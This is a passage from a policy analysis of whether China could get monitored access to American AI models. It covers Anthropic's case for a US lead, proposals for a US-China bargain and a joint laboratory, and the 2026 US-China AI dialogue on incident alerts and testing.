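The country would do best to run Chinese weights at home for tax records and ordinary administration, and use an American API for problems where the newest models are much better. Having two suppliers also lets it bargain with each. It would lose some of that leverage if China stopped publishing its best models.

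If the United States demands the exclusivity it asked of the UAE, the country should refuse unless it gets a very large benefit in return, such as the chips and military protection that the UAE receives. If the hospital gave up its Chinese model and had no other substitute, it would lose 100 a day instead of 10 when the American service stopped.

The country most likely to accept monitored access is therefore not one whose spies or AI programme worry Washington most. Supporters could count its acceptance as a success if they want to spread the benefits of AI, but not if they want to reduce theft or slow a race with China.

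### American views on engaging China

Anthropic would be one of the most likely suppliers of monitored access, but it argues for a larger lead over China instead. In its May 2026 essay *2028*, Anthropic says it wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use frontier AI to automate repression and strengthen its armed forces. It also expects a close race to push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly.

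Anthropic asks policymakers to build the lead by tightening chip controls and restricting Chinese developers' access to American models, which they also use in their own AI research. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they will go best if America is far ahead. Restrictions on its Chinese competitors would benefit Anthropic commercially, though it has also given up Chinese revenue. Its argument about repression does not depend on its motives, and a monitored service for hospitals would address only part of that argument. Its argument about talks is weaker, because a rival that is far behind may have less to offer and less reason to trust the leader.

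The administration also wants to preserve the US lead. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Seth (2026) reports in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* that Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, defended the brief June curbs on foreign access to Fable and Mythos as a way to protect infrastructure.

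Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, favour a bargain with Beijing alongside continued competition. They think chip controls can delay powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it, because China has the engineers and will eventually get the computing power. They recommend that Washington assure Beijing that the United States does not intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule, and that the two sides agree on limits they can verify, probably by tracking computing power.

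Their proposal does not include monitored access, but they also want the US government to pay for repairing flaws in open-source software on a large scale, which could provide some of the same benefit. China would get safer software without sending any queries to an American company, and Washington could not take back the published repairs. China would still need its own tools for its private code.

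Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose a more ambitious plan in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They point out that copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leader could end the race by sharing its best one. But a promise to share would not be credible, because the leader could keep a better model secret and hand over an inferior one. The same objection applies to offering access through an API.

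One proposal is to merge a leading laboratory from each country and give the merged laboratory enough money, chips and talent to make it the best in the world. Each country would get its own version of the laboratory's model. The countries would also split the computing power for inference roughly equally, since the best model is of little use to a state that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival. A monitored API with a national quota would clearly not meet this condition.

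The joint laboratory would solve the problem of revocable access, because both countries would hold the technology. It would only partly solve the problem of secrecy, because either country could use what its researchers learned there to build something better at home. The plan depends on funding the joint laboratory so well that a secret one could not keep up. It would also require Washington to give China the chips and know-how that it is now trying hardest to withhold.

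### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have started talking about AI, but public accounts of the talks do not mention access to American models. China announced a government dialogue on AI after President Trump's visit in May, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

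Trump and Xi Jinping formally established the dialogue in Washington on 24 September. The two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" of what Trump prefers to call super intelligence, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. "Benefits" could include shared access, but the quoted text does not mention it, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that the meeting left technology competition unresolved.

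The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had described a dialogue that would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts. Trump and Xi then met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on advanced chips and on renting them abroad. The administration was therefore cooperating on safety while further restricting what China could use.

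Access is most likely to enter the talks through testing. The two sides can exchange testing methods without access to each other's models, but to check the other's results, either side's testers would have to query a model the other controlled. A small, temporary API account for government testers would expose far less than a national service, and losing it would do little harm. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when they may have to decide what happens to their tariff truce.
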